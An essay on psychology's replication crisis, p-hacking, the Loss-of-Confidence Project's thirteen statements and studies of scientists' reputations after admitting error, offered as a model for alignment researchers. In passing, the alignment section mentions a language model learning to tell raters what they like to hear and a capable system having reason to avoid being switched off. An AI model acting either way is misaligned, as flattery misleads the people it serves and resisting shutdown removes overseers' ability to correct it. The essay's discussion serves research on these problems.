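# Self-correction in psychology after the replication crisis as a model for alignment researchers

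## The replication crisis and the question it raises for alignment research

In the early 2010s psychologists began repeating well-known experiments in their field and often failed to get the original results. Most people in the field call this the replication crisis, though Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, note that some prefer "revolution" or "renaissance". Methodologists had warned for decades about small samples, unpublished negative results and the lack of repeat studies, but few colleagues acted until the failures accumulated.

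After the crisis, researchers whose papers relied on methods that colleagues now thought unsound faced an awkward decision. They could admit the problem in public, or adopt better methods and leave the old papers alone. Many said nothing, according to the psychologist Julia Rohrer (*A self-correcting fallacy*, 2021). A few publicly disowned their results. Their experience is relevant to AI alignment research, a younger field whose members also come to doubt things they have published and have fewer ways of finding out who was right.

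### Repeating a study

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its result recurs. Nosek and colleagues distinguish this from a test of reproducibility, which reruns the original analysis on the original data, and a test of robustness, which tries a different analysis on those data. Usage varies, and the best-known replication project of the period has "reproducibility" in its title.

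No replication copies the original exactly, because the participants, the place and the year all change. Whoever calls a new study a replication assumes that these differences do not matter to the effect. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus matters to the original claim. So an author whose finding fails to replicate can nearly always reply that the new team changed something important, and is sometimes right. Even when a replication succeeds, both studies may have used the same faulty measure, in which case the result may recur reliably without meaning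 what the authors think it means.

### False positives without fraud

A typical psychology experiment compares groups and reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real effect existed. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant, and journals have long preferred significant results. A researcher who runs a single planned test of a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of a false positive. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 14% for three tests and 40% for ten.

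P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that give a significant result, with or without any intent to mislead. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used 15,000 simulated samples to measure how often this produces false positives. They generated random data with no real effect, starting with two groups of 20 observations, and simulated some ordinary choices a researcher might make after seeing the data. They then counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

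| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate at p < .05 |
|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether it interacts with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Each freedom looks minor on its own. With all four, a researcher studying nothing is more likely than not to find something.

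Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with real people. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track that came with Windows 7, then asked for their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. A standard analysis that adjusted for father's age found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = .040). This led to the impossible conclusion that a song had changed when people were born.

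None of this requires bad faith. Researchers who measure reaction times, for instance, usually discard responses that are too fast to be genuine. In roughly 30 articles, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among several other rules. Any of these is defensible, and a researcher hoping for a result will tend to be persuaded by whichever one produces it.

P-hacking is one of what psychologists call questionable research practices, which fall short of fraud but make false findings more likely. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Steroids of Scientific Competition*, lists others, such as leaving out some of the outcomes a study measured or presenting a surprise finding as though the researchers had predicted it. The article also describes a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists at major American universities, reported in *Measuring the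 Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012). The survey included incentives for truthful answers and also asked respondents how common they thought each practice was among other researchers. John and colleagues inferred that the true rate for certain practices approached 100%. That estimate rests partly on people's guesses about their colleagues, so the direct admissions are firmer evidence, and they were also high. According to Simmons and colleagues, about 70% of respondents admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

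The high rate of positive results was another sign that something was wrong, and it was visible in the journals themselves. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Nosek and colleagues report that the median power of published psychology studies was often below 50%. Even if every hypothesis had been true, fewer than half of the studies should have reached significance, but 90% or more of the published ones did. Either negative results were going unpublished or researchers were reworking their data until the results turned positive, and probably both.

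### One hundred replications

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the first large attempt to measure how many published findings would replicate. It reported 100 replications, completed by a group of 270 authors, of studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals. Each team picked an article from a limited pool, by default took the last experiment in it, and named one key result to test. The team then sought the original materials, sent its plan to the original authors for criticism, and registered the plan publicly before running the study. Registering the plan in advance removed most of the freedom exploited in the simulations.

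Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92%, so if all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 should have reached significance again. Only 35 did, or 36%. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 effects replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology. Results with stronger initial evidence replicated more often: 20 of the 32 with original p-values below .001 did, compared with 2 of the 11 with p-values above .04. This pattern is consistent with many marginal results having reached significance through selective analysis and selective publication, which the collaboration considered a plausible explanation.

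The famous 36% figure needs careful interpretation, because the collaboration also used other measures. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect size fell inside the replication's margin of error, and 68% of effects were significant when the analysts pooled old and new data, on the generous assumption that the old data were unbiased. The studies were also not a random sample of psychology, since people were less willing to repeat expensive ones. The collaboration said plainly that it had not shown any of the 100 effects to be true or false, because one failed attempt can result from chance or an unnoticed difference in the sample. But the project did weaken the assumption that a significant result in a good journal is, by itself, strong evidence.

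Later work found a somewhat higher replication rate in psychology and similar problems in other social and behavioral sciences. Tyner and colleagues published their results in April 2026 as part of SCORE, a research credibility program that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). They tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 social and behavioral science journals, and 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test of significance. The rate was 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers and 42.5% for the 24 economics papers. The sampling differed too much from that of 2015 for the higher rate to prove improvement, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication within their own sample.

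### Who corrects an error

All of this was collective self-correction, in which people other than the author find and fix errors through review, criticism and replication. This is what most people mean when they call science self-correcting. Individual self-correction, in which researchers publicly point out an error in their own earlier work or say they no longer believe its findings, is much rarer. The distinction comes from Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), who collected signed statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They concede that a field can get by without such admissions in the long run, but claim that it would get to the truth faster with them.

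A field can be slow to correct itself, even after the evidence is available. *On the Right Side of Being Wrong*, an article in APS Observer, describes work by Tom Hardwicke and colleagues on four findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. Favorable citations of the original papers declined only a little after the replications. The same article reports a study by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, who found that papers that had failed to replicate drew more citations than the others, and that only 12% of those citations mentioned the failure.

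One reason to involve authors is that they know things about their studies that readers can't learn from the published results. A reader of the Beatles experiment sees one comparison with p = .040 and cannot tell from it how many others the researchers tried. The same is true of any study with a dropped condition, an unreported measure or a late change to a cut-off. Unless the authors kept and shared a full record, much of this information exists only in their files and memories.

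Correcting a paper can also take its author much less work than it takes an outsider. An author who remembers trying five analyses and reporting the best one can say so in a paragraph. An outsider with doubts may have to reconstruct the procedure from a thin methods section, ask for the data (often without success, according to Rohrer and colleagues) and recalculate the statistics. Even this modest kind of checking is unreliable. Nosek and colleagues cite one team that could reproduce only 70% of 232 published results. If doubts remain, the outsider can run a replication, but that may be very expensive or impossible. The 100 replications of 2015 took about three years, and teams started another 13 that they did not finish in time.

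Such a paragraph does not refute the finding. A p-hacked effect may still be real, and the admission only removes a reason to believe in it. Authors can also misremember, or blame the wrong flaw. Rohrer and colleagues therefore present self-correction as a guide to replication, and only in some cases as a substitute for it. More than 30 million scientific articles have been published since 1965, so nobody can repeat everything, and an author's admission would help others choose what to replicate. Their argument is that admitting a flaw takes less work than running a replication. They do not measure how much wasted work such admissions would save, but it is hard to see how the information would leave other researchers worse off.

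### What alignment researchers publish

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect when the systems do not. For example, a language model that learns from human ratings may learn to tell the raters what they like to hear. Some researchers design training methods to prevent such failures, some build tests to catch them, and others study the internal workings of models or reason about the likely behavior of much more capable systems. They work at universities, nonprofit institutes and the companies that build the models. Some of their papers go through peer review at machine-learning conferences. Much of the work appears as preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, as reports by AI laboratories on their own systems, or as posts on public forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where commenters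 do part of a peer reviewer's job.

Alignment researchers make several kinds of claims. They report experimental findings, such as that a certain training method made a certain model deceive its users less often. They make arguments, for instance that a capable system with almost any goal would have some reason to avoid being switched off. They forecast when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, and they defend research strategies, holding that one line of work deserves years of effort and another is a dead end. The experimental findings are the most like those in psychology, since someone with access to the same model can often repeat the test. Many of the other claims concern systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can also change their minds about any of these claims without having made a mistake. A forecaster who revises a date because of new evidence may have had good reasons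 for the earlier date.

Rohrer describes self-correction in psychology as a collective action problem. Admitting an error benefits everyone who might have built on the bad result, but the author loses time that could have gone into new papers and perhaps some reputation. She adds that the damage to reputation may be smaller than people fear. So even if admitting errors is good for a field, it is unclear whether it is good for the person who does it. Psychologists have gathered some evidence on that question.

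It is much less clear whether the answer carries over to claims that are hard to test. Another laboratory may repeat a psychologist's weak study, which gives the psychologist a reason to admit the weakness first. A researcher with a doubtful argument about future AI systems may face no such test for years. Readers who cannot check the claim will also struggle to tell a real correction from a change of view that follows fashion or an employer's interests. But when no outside test is coming, a researcher's own account of why they stopped believing something may be among the best evidence available to others.

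## The Loss-of-Confidence Project

Psychology's best-known account of this kind came from Dana Carney of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2010 she was first author of a paper in *Psychological Science* reporting that holding "power poses", expansive postures such as standing with hands on hips, changed people's feelings, behavior and hormones. One co-author, Amy Cuddy of Harvard, made the idea famous in a TED talk that had more than 36 million viewers by 2016, according to Michigan Public's *'Power Poses' Co-Author* (2016).

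On September 25, 2016, Carney posted a statement titled "My Position on Power Poses" on her website. Freethink's *What happens if scientists lose faith in their own research?* quotes its central sentence, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real". She explained that evidence against the effect had been mounting since early 2015, as other researchers tried and failed to replicate the result. Her laboratory had already stopped studying the topic. She had also reviewed failed replications for journals and almost always recommended publishing them, as she wrote in a passage quoted in Retraction Watch's *Yes, “power pose” study is flawed, but shouldn’t be retracted* (2016).

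Carney also disclosed details of her team's work in 2010, most of which readers of the paper could not have known. She pointed to the tiny sample, called the effects "small and barely there in many cases" and acknowledged p-hacking. A commenter at Retraction Watch identified four practices in her statement: looking at the results before deciding when to stop collecting data, rounding p-values down, dropping outliers selectively and reporting only some of the outcomes measured. Simmons and colleagues had simulated versions of two of these, flexible stopping and a choice of outcomes.

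Carney opposed a retraction. She told Retraction Watch that the data were real, that the team had acted in good faith and used procedures the field then accepted, and that retraction was for fake data or falsified analysis. The journal's editor, Stephen Lindsay, thought the evidence for the paper's claims was weak but had no plan to pursue a retraction for that reason. So the paper stayed in the journal, and its readers might never find Carney's disavowal, which was on a personal website. Her coauthor Cuddy defended the research despite the disavowal, and Forbes later reported that Cuddy had successfully refuted its critics.

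Her statement set off a discussion in PsychMAP, a Facebook group for psychologists interested in research methods, and the Loss-of-Confidence Project grew out of it. Rohrer ran the project with Christopher Chabris of the Geisinger Health System and Tal Yarkoni of the University of Texas at Austin. They set up a website and invited psychologists to submit loss-of-confidence statements explaining why they no longer trusted the central result of one of their own papers. They hoped to make such admissions normal and to reward those who made them. Everyone who submitted a statement became a co-author of the resulting article, according to the slides for Rohrer's *The Loss-of-Confidence Project*.

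### Who could submit a statement

Rohrer and colleagues set four conditions:

- The study was an empirical report of a new finding.
- The author had lost confidence in its primary or central result.
- The loss of confidence came mainly from theoretical or methodological problems in the study's design or analysis.
- The author took responsibility for the errors.

The last two conditions ruled out psychologists who doubted a finding only because other people had failed to replicate it. Such an author may have made no mistake, because a careful study can produce a false positive by chance. Giving up the finding then brings little embarrassment. Rohrer told APS Observer that the organizers had chosen the situations in which it is hardest to be open, because their main goal was to remove the stigma attached to them.

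Some psychologists whose findings had failed to replicate were already saying so elsewhere. Freethink describes two of them. Will Gervais of the University of Kentucky had co-written a 2012 paper in *Science* claiming that analytical thinking makes people less religious, and he posted a statement on his website after an outside team could not replicate it. Daniël Lakens of Eindhoven University of Technology put a loss-of-confidence statement into a commentary after a meta-analysis and a large replication raised doubts about one of his papers. Carney's statement only partly fits the project's rules. She disclosed serious methodological problems, but she said she changed her mind because of the evidence that had accumulated since.

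The requirement that authors take responsibility was also meant to stop researchers from using the website to expose their co-authors' errors. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the organizers did not want to run a system for whistleblowers. They limited the project to psychology because they lacked the expertise to judge statements from other fields. Their FAQ invited people in those fields to start similar projects.

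It was not always clear whether a researcher had made a mistake or had revised a conclusion in light of new evidence. Thomas Zentall had found that pigeons were indifferent between an option that always gave food and one that gave food half the time, with a signal announcing the outcome. He concluded that only the value of the signal for food mattered to them. After longer training, though, pigeons came to prefer the gamble, and he concluded that a second mechanism was also involved, similar to the elation of a gambler who hits the jackpot. Zentall called his earlier omission of this mechanism an error. Rohrer and colleagues accepted his statement but remarked that it came close to how science should normally advance. They also asked when a researcher should abandon a methodological decision because of other studies that might themselves be wrong.

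### The thirteen statements

The project's website drew about 4,700 page views, and public comment was overwhelmingly positive. But between December 2017 and July 2018, the organizers received statements about only six papers. They posted a preprint of their article, reopened the call and received seven more. Rohrer recalls that even these came slowly and after repeated requests.

| Statement by (year of paper) | Original claim | Reason for losing confidence | Group |
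|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson (2010) | A new test measures mixed stereotypes, such as lawyers as competent but cold | The two studies tested different hypotheses; the paper omitted a third test that complicated the story | Methodological error, p-hacking |
| Chabris (1992) | Chess masters recognize positions better with the right half of the brain | He and his co-author tried several rules for removing outliers and kept a favorable one | P-hacking |
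| Jones and DeBruine (2015) | Women prefer more attractive makeup when their testosterone is high | The statistical model made false positives more likely | Methodological error |
| Heyman (2015) | An experiment with word pairs can separate two ways in which one word primes another | The types of word pair also differed in other respects | Invalid inference |
| Lucas (2001) | Extraverts respond to pleasant situations, whether or not these are social | Small samples; unwelcome results prompted a search for participants to exclude | P-hacking |
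| Schmukle (2007) | Men's finger lengths correlate with their implicit gender self-concept | He reported one significant result and omitted the others | P-hacking |
| Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2013) | Germans with noble-sounding surnames are more often managers | The model did not properly account for how common each name was | Methodological error |
| Zentall (2016) | The value of a signal for food determines pigeons' choices | A later experiment pointed to a second mechanism | Invalid inference |
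| Strand (2018) | A pulsing circle makes listening to speech less effortful | A programming error slowed responses in one condition | Methodological error |
| Vazire (2010) | People judge some of their own traits best, and peers judge others best | She ran many analyses and reported the most striking | P-hacking |
| Willén (2012) | Swedish courts' criteria barely separate offenders' lies from truths | She knew which accounts were true while coding them, and presented late hypotheses as planned | P-hacking |
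| Witt (2008) | Squeezing a ball interferes with a tool's effect on perceived distance | The analysis treated repeated answers from one person as independent; small samples | Methodological error |
| Yarkoni (2005) | Activity in one brain region strongly predicts people's choices | Arbitrary thresholds, low power and naive theory | Invalid inference, p-hacking |

Rohrer and colleagues count five statements of methodological error, four of invalid inference and seven of p-hacking. The groups overlap, so the counts add up to more than the total of 13 statements. The article names only three people in the invalid-inference group, so it is unclear who the fourth is. The methodological errors include faulty statistical models and a programming mistake, and correcting them usually removed the key result. In an invalid inference, the numbers may be right but do not support the conclusion.

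Stefan Schmukle's statement shows how reasonable p-hacking can feel at the time. He had two versions of a test of implicit gender self-concept, one with pictures and one with words, and he measured fingers both with a caliper and from scans. That made four possible correlations for men, and only the one between the picture test and the scans was significant (*r* = .36, *p* = .02). He reported only that correlation, which he could justify because earlier research favored pictures and the scan measurements were averaged across two raters. Four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive, though the chance here was probably somewhat lower because his measures overlapped. He now thinks the result is very likely a false positive.

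Several submitters blamed their poor grasp of statistics at the time, but Chabris could only partly blame his. When he submitted his chess paper in the early 1990s, a reviewer asked for about ten more analyses. He and his co-author refused, telling the editor that so many tests on one data set would invalidate the p-values, and the editor agreed. But they had already analyzed the data in many ways themselves and reported the most favorable result.

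Simine Vazire's statement concerned the most cited of the 13 papers, which had 740 of their 1,559 total citations. In it she compared people's reports about their own personalities with reports by their peers. Under the model she proposed, self-reports are the better guide to fairly neutral traits that outsiders can hardly see, and peer reports are the better guide to visible traits that most people consider very good or very bad.

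Vazire disclosed that she had run many more analyses than she reported. She chose the ones that made the contrast between self-reports and peer reports most striking, and she worked out the explanation after seeing the pattern. She described this as basically p-hacking, but noted that it didn't fit the strict definition because most of her results were not statistically significant. A skeptical reader checking the paper for p-values just under .05 would therefore have found little evidence of the problem, but Vazire, as the sole author, knew what she had left out. The model may still be right, but readers now know to discount the 2010 data as support for it.

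Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Luis Uhlmann, by contrast, learned of their error from an outsider. The Association for Psychological Science's *Surnames Not Linked to Career Status After All* describes their study of nearly 223,000 employees and managers in German private firms, who had 84 surnames among them. Eleven of the names, such as Kaiser ("emperor"), sounded noble, and many others came from ordinary trades. People with noble-sounding names were more often managers.

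Uri Simonsohn, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, reanalyzed an expanded version of the data. The database overstated the relative share of people with uncommon surnames, which skewed the comparison. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had controlled for how common each name was, but only with a linear term, which assumes that the outcome changes at a constant rate as names become more common. The real relationship was curved, so some of the effect of rarity remained and looked like an effect of nobility. Simonsohn instead compared each noble name with other surnames of the same frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 12% of people called Kaiser were managers, compared with 13% of people with equally common names.

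The original authors and their critic then wrote the correction together and published it in the same journal. *Matched-names analysis reveals no evidence of name-meaning effects* (Silberzahn, Simonsohn and Uhlmann) concluded that name frequency was the likelier explanation. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) praised the two original authors for an attitude he called "disturbingly rare", though he did not think critics and authors should be expected to collaborate. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) say the episode led to their interest in crowdsourced analysis, in which many teams test the same hypothesis on the same data and compare their answers.

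Even this unusually clear correction did not reach everyone. In January 2018, more than three years later, a major German weekly cited the original finding as if it were still valid. Rohrer and colleagues note that the journalist, once alerted, published a correction within a month.

The case was eligible despite Simonsohn's part in it, because the fault lay in the authors' own model. But in the published statements, only one other pair of submitters, Jones and DeBruine, credited an outsider with finding the problem. A colleague who wanted to use their open data for a workshop had noticed a flaw in their analysis. Most of the others recognized their mistakes in hindsight or came across them in later work, although they may have learned what to look for from psychology's wider argument about methods. Researchers can evidently come to distrust a result before anyone has challenged it, which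 is encouraging for alignment, where there are few outside tests.

It is less clear how much a statement should change a reader's view of a study. Rohrer and colleagues argue that readers should at least take account of any hidden analyses it reveals, and they suggest giving some weight to the loss of confidence itself. They are responding to the view that authors have no special authority over their findings, so their loss of confidence should change nothing. Authors have usually thought about a study longer than a casual reader has, and they have reasons to judge it kindly, so if they give up on it anyway, the evidence against it may be especially strong. This argument is weaker if an author's colleagues admire such admissions, because the author then has something to gain from making one.

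### Who loses confidence and who says so

The project produced only thirteen statements, perhaps because few psychologists had anything to admit, or because few wanted to admit it. To find out which, the team also ran an anonymous online survey open to scientists in any field. The 316 people who completed it ranged from graduate students to tenured professors. About nine in ten worked in Europe or the United States. Thirty-seven percent said they worked in a psychology department, and 43% did not name a department.

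| Respondents who | Number | Share of all 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 316 | 100% |
| Had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings | 139 | 44% |
| Attributed this to a mistake or poor judgment by the researchers | 78 | 25% |
| Took primary responsibility for it | 39 | 12% |

Another 45 people were not sure whether they had lost confidence. Some had never had much confidence in the paper. Others still believed in the effect but no longer in their explanation of it, or the reverse.

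The 39 people in the last row had reasons that matched the project's own criteria. Some worked outside psychology and could not have taken part, but 39 is still three times the number of statements the organizers collected in more than a year.

Of the 78 who blamed a mistake by the researchers, 28 said they bore little or no responsibility for it. The project excluded people in that position. A comment in Rohrer's slides illustrates the difficulty. The respondent, then a junior co-author, had collected and cleaned the data and suspected that some of the results came from questionable practices, but did little about it. Such practices were the most common reason for losing confidence, and about 72 of the 139 named them.

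Only 24 of the 139 people who had lost confidence in a paper (17%) had said so publicly. Three of them had retracted or formally corrected the paper. The other 21 had used a later publication, a conference talk, a blog post or something similar, with no direct link to the original article. One person did not answer, and the remaining 114 had said nothing publicly.

| Reason for not going public | Share | People out of 114 |
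|---|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% | 78 |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% | 52 |
| Worry about hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% | 38 |
| No appropriate venue | 25% | 28 or 29 |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% | 28 or 29 |
| Worry about how others would perceive it | 24% | 27 |

Respondents could choose several reasons and on average chose more than two. Uncertainty was the most common reason by a wide margin, and fear of other people's reactions was the least common. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that most of the researchers had an unresolved doubt rather than a known error, and that they often thought few people would care.

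The reasons in the table are hard to separate. Scientists who doubt their own analysis can often resolve the doubt by rerunning it, but may put this off because they dread the answer. One respondent had not found the time to redo analyses that they already knew were wrong. Scientists who worry about their co-authors may also worry about their own standing with them, particularly if the co-authors are senior. Rohrer told Freethink that co-authors at different stages of their careers might disagree about whether to submit a statement. People may also find it easier to report uncertainty than fear, even in an anonymous survey.

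If uncertainty is the main obstacle, it should be a larger one in alignment research, where researchers often have no replications to consult.

### How representative the evidence is

Rohrer and colleagues warn that their respondents were not representative. They advertised the survey on Twitter and through Facebook pages and mailing lists for scientists, including PsychMAP and the Psychological Methods Discussion Group. People who read such forums are more likely than most to have followed the debate about p-hacking and to have reconsidered their own work. Researchers with a doubtful paper also had more reason to answer a survey about doubtful papers. Both effects would make the 44% figure higher than the true rate.

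The same selection may have inflated the 17%, since people who care about reform are probably more willing than others to publish their doubts. If so, scientists in general stay silent even more often. The survey is therefore better evidence that most losses of confidence stay private than of how often they happen.

The 44% is also a share of researchers rather than papers, so someone who distrusts one article out of 50 counts the same as someone who distrusts ten. Rohrer and colleagues cautiously estimate the number of papers affected. Researchers publish more than a million articles a year. If a third are empirical reports and 1% of those eventually lose an author's confidence, the total would be about 3,300 a year. The 1% is a deliberately low assumption, not a survey result.

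The 13 statements came from an even narrower group. Chabris and Yarkoni, who each wrote one, were among the project's organizers, and Schmukle was Rohrer's supervisor. Apart from theirs, an open call to all of psychology produced ten statements. The organizers had been unsure they would get any, and say that by this standard 13 could count as a clear success. They also say that hundreds or thousands of researchers could probably have submitted one. Many may never have heard of the project, and others may have had no time to revisit their old work.

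Most of the submitters also appear to have been established researchers, although the article lists their institutions and not their ranks. Eight of the 13 papers dated from 2012 or earlier, so their submitters had been publishing for at least five years when the call opened. Chabris's paper was 25 years old. Someone with a long record can disown one paper and still have the rest. A commenter at Retraction Watch made a harsher version of this point about Carney, arguing that her disclosure took little bravery because she already had tenure.

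Rebecca Willén was in a less secure position. She worked as an independent researcher and had made some of her disclosures in her doctoral thesis. She told Freethink that her resistance to questionable practices during her PhD had made her unpopular in her department, and that she had spent years torn between her conscience and loyalty to colleagues she respected. She urged others to come forward soon, because she expected people to become less forgiving.

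Some survey respondents had more to lose. One, quoted in Rohrer's slides, wrote that going public "would hurt my career plans". Another needed published papers to get a PhD and described pressure from a supervisor to make the story more attractive through questionable practices. That respondent had stopped caring and planned to leave science anyway.

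## How scientists who admit error are judged in experiments

In the loss-of-confidence survey, about a quarter of the researchers who had kept quiet worried about how others would perceive them. Psychologists have tested whether such worries are justified, mostly with short invented stories. Participants typically read about a scientist whose published finding another laboratory has failed to replicate. Depending on the version, the scientist admits to having been wrong, stands by the finding or stays silent. Participants then rate the scientist's competence and honesty, and sometimes how likely the finding is to be true. The versions are otherwise nearly identical, so the experimenters can attribute a difference in ratings to the scientist's response. Researchers in this area use the term "wrongness admission" for a public statement that one was wrong about a claim.

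Experiments mostly find that scientists are judged more favorably when they admit error, but the size of the advantage depends on the alternative. When a finding has just failed in public, people already know about the problem, and the scientist can only choose how to respond. A scientist who notices a flaw privately can also say nothing, leaving the field unaware of it. Most people who wrote loss-of-confidence statements were in this second position, which fewer experiments have tested.

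### When the failure is already public

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, a story in which an independent laboratory tried to replicate a finding on a large scale and failed, then adjusted the methods and failed again. The replicators published the result and wrote on a blog that the original effect was probably a false positive. The original author replied online. In one version, the author wrote, "in light of the evidence, it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In the other, the author questioned the replication and still believed in the effect.

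Half the participants imagined that the finding was another scientist's, and half imagined that it was one of their own that they were particularly proud of. Each half was split between two versions of the reply, making four groups of about 70 people. Everyone answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation. People judging another scientist said what they themselves would think, while people imagining their own case said what other scientists would think.

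| Topic of the questions | Another scientist admits | Another scientist refuses | Oneself, admitting | Oneself, refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding | 2.04 | 2.55 | 2.74 | 3.01 |
| Suspicion of other work | 2.05 | 2.27 | 3.04 | 2.86 |
| Scientific reputation | 2.03 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Social reputation | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 2.88 |
| All 15 questions | 2.09 | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.90 |

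Participants judged another scientist less harshly after an admission (an average score of 2.09) than after a refusal (2.38), a gap of about half a standard deviation. The difference was largest on questions about the original finding, including whether the scientist had used questionable research practices. It was small and not significant on social questions, such as willingness to collaborate with the scientist. Fetterman and Sassenberg suggest that people take an admission as a sign of general honesty and a refusal as a sign that the scientist has something to hide.

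Even the scientist who refused to admit error scored on the favorable side of the scale's midpoint, but Fetterman and Sassenberg advise against taking the absolute scores literally. They also had no neutral version of the story for comparison. Their data therefore show that admitting error earns better ratings than refusing to, but not whether it restores a scientist's reputation to what it was before the failure.

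Scientists who imagined their own finding failing to replicate expected much harsher judgment than participants gave when judging someone else. They predicted an average score of 2.87, compared with the 2.24 participants gave, a difference of about one standard deviation. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage a failed replication does to them. They may be right, but one group predicted their colleagues' opinions while the other reported their own, and most people like to think of themselves as fair judges. If participants understated how harshly they would treat a real colleague, scientists overestimate the damage by less than these scores suggest.

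The two psychologists had also predicted that scientists would expect an admission to do harm when in fact it helps. This prediction held on only one of the four subscales. Participants imagining their own case expected colleagues to be slightly more suspicious of their other work after an admission, whereas participants judging someone else were slightly less suspicious (p = .025). This is weak evidence, since a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below .0125. On the other subscales, participants expected an admission to help a little or to make no difference.

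So these scientists feared a failed replication a good deal but hardly feared admitting error. Fear of how colleagues will react to an admission may not be the main reason scientists stay quiet. The loss-of-confidence survey is consistent with this, since uncertainty was the main reason for silence there.

These participants were probably more sympathetic to admissions than most scientists are. Many came to the study through Twitter, where psychologists were then arguing about replication. On a scale from 1 ("hardcore replicator") to 5 ("replications are unimportant"), 49% placed themselves at 2 and only 1% at 5. Fetterman and Sassenberg suspect that this explains why their prediction mostly failed. In unpublished experiments on arguments at work, they and a third researcher, Stolze, had found that people did expect an admission to hurt them, although it improved the ratings.

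Fetterman and his colleagues later added silence as an option, according to *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, a University of Houston press release. After a failed replication, the scientist in the story admitted being wrong, stood by the effect or had "no comment regarding the replication study". Participants rated the scientist who admitted error as more expert, honest and benevolent than one who stood by the effect or declined to comment.

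It is less certain that one scientist's admission improves the standing of science in general. Fetterman says that perceived trustworthiness "mediates" the link between a scientist's humility and the public's trust in research, meaning that people who trusted the scientist more also tended to trust research more. Researchers can find mediation even when admissions produce no measurable overall rise in trust in science.

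### When only the author knows

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, included a case in which a researcher discovers the problem alone. They surveyed 4,786 American adults and smaller samples of undergraduates and psychology researchers. Participants first rated "Researcher X", who had found and published an interesting result, and then rated X again after each of eight possible developments. In one, X repeated the study, failed to get the result and published the failure.

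*Facets of Trust in Science* (Brohmer, Ceh and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in German with 564 Austrians and gave the anonymous researchers common Austrian surnames to make the stories easier to follow. The table lists changes from the first rating as Cohen's *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The American columns give only the direction of the change for some developments.

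| What happens after publication | Ability, US | Ethics, US | Competence, Austria | Ethics, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicates the result | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.37 | +0.29 |
| Another researcher fails to replicate it | lower | lower | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| The same, and X criticizes the replication | lower | lower | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| The same, and X agrees the result may be wrong | higher | higher | −0.05 | +0.23 |
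| The same, and X runs a new study to find out why | higher | higher | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| X's own replication fails, and X publishes this | +0.26 | +0.44 | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| X's own replication fails, and X dismisses it | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.73 | −0.72 |
| X moves on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

When someone else failed to replicate X's result, X's ratings depended heavily on how X reacted. Participants in Austria rated X's competence half a standard deviation lower if the story ended with the failure. If X agreed that the original result might be wrong, that drop nearly disappeared, and ratings of X's ethics rose above their starting point. Participants in both countries rated X higher still if X ran a new study to explain the discrepancy. American participants even thought the original result slightly more likely to be true after hearing that X had started such a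 study, without being told its outcome.

Americans gave X credit for publishing the failure that X had discovered alone, especially in their ratings of X's ethics, which rose more than they did after a successful replication. Austrians gave almost no credit. Their ratings of X's competence fell by 0.14. For their ratings of X's ethics, the article's table has +0.14 and its text has −0.14, but the minus sign is probably a slip, since the average rating rose. A change of 0.14 in either direction is within the ±0.20 range that Brohmer and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as practically no change. They suggest that Austrians regard checking one's own results as useful but nothing special.

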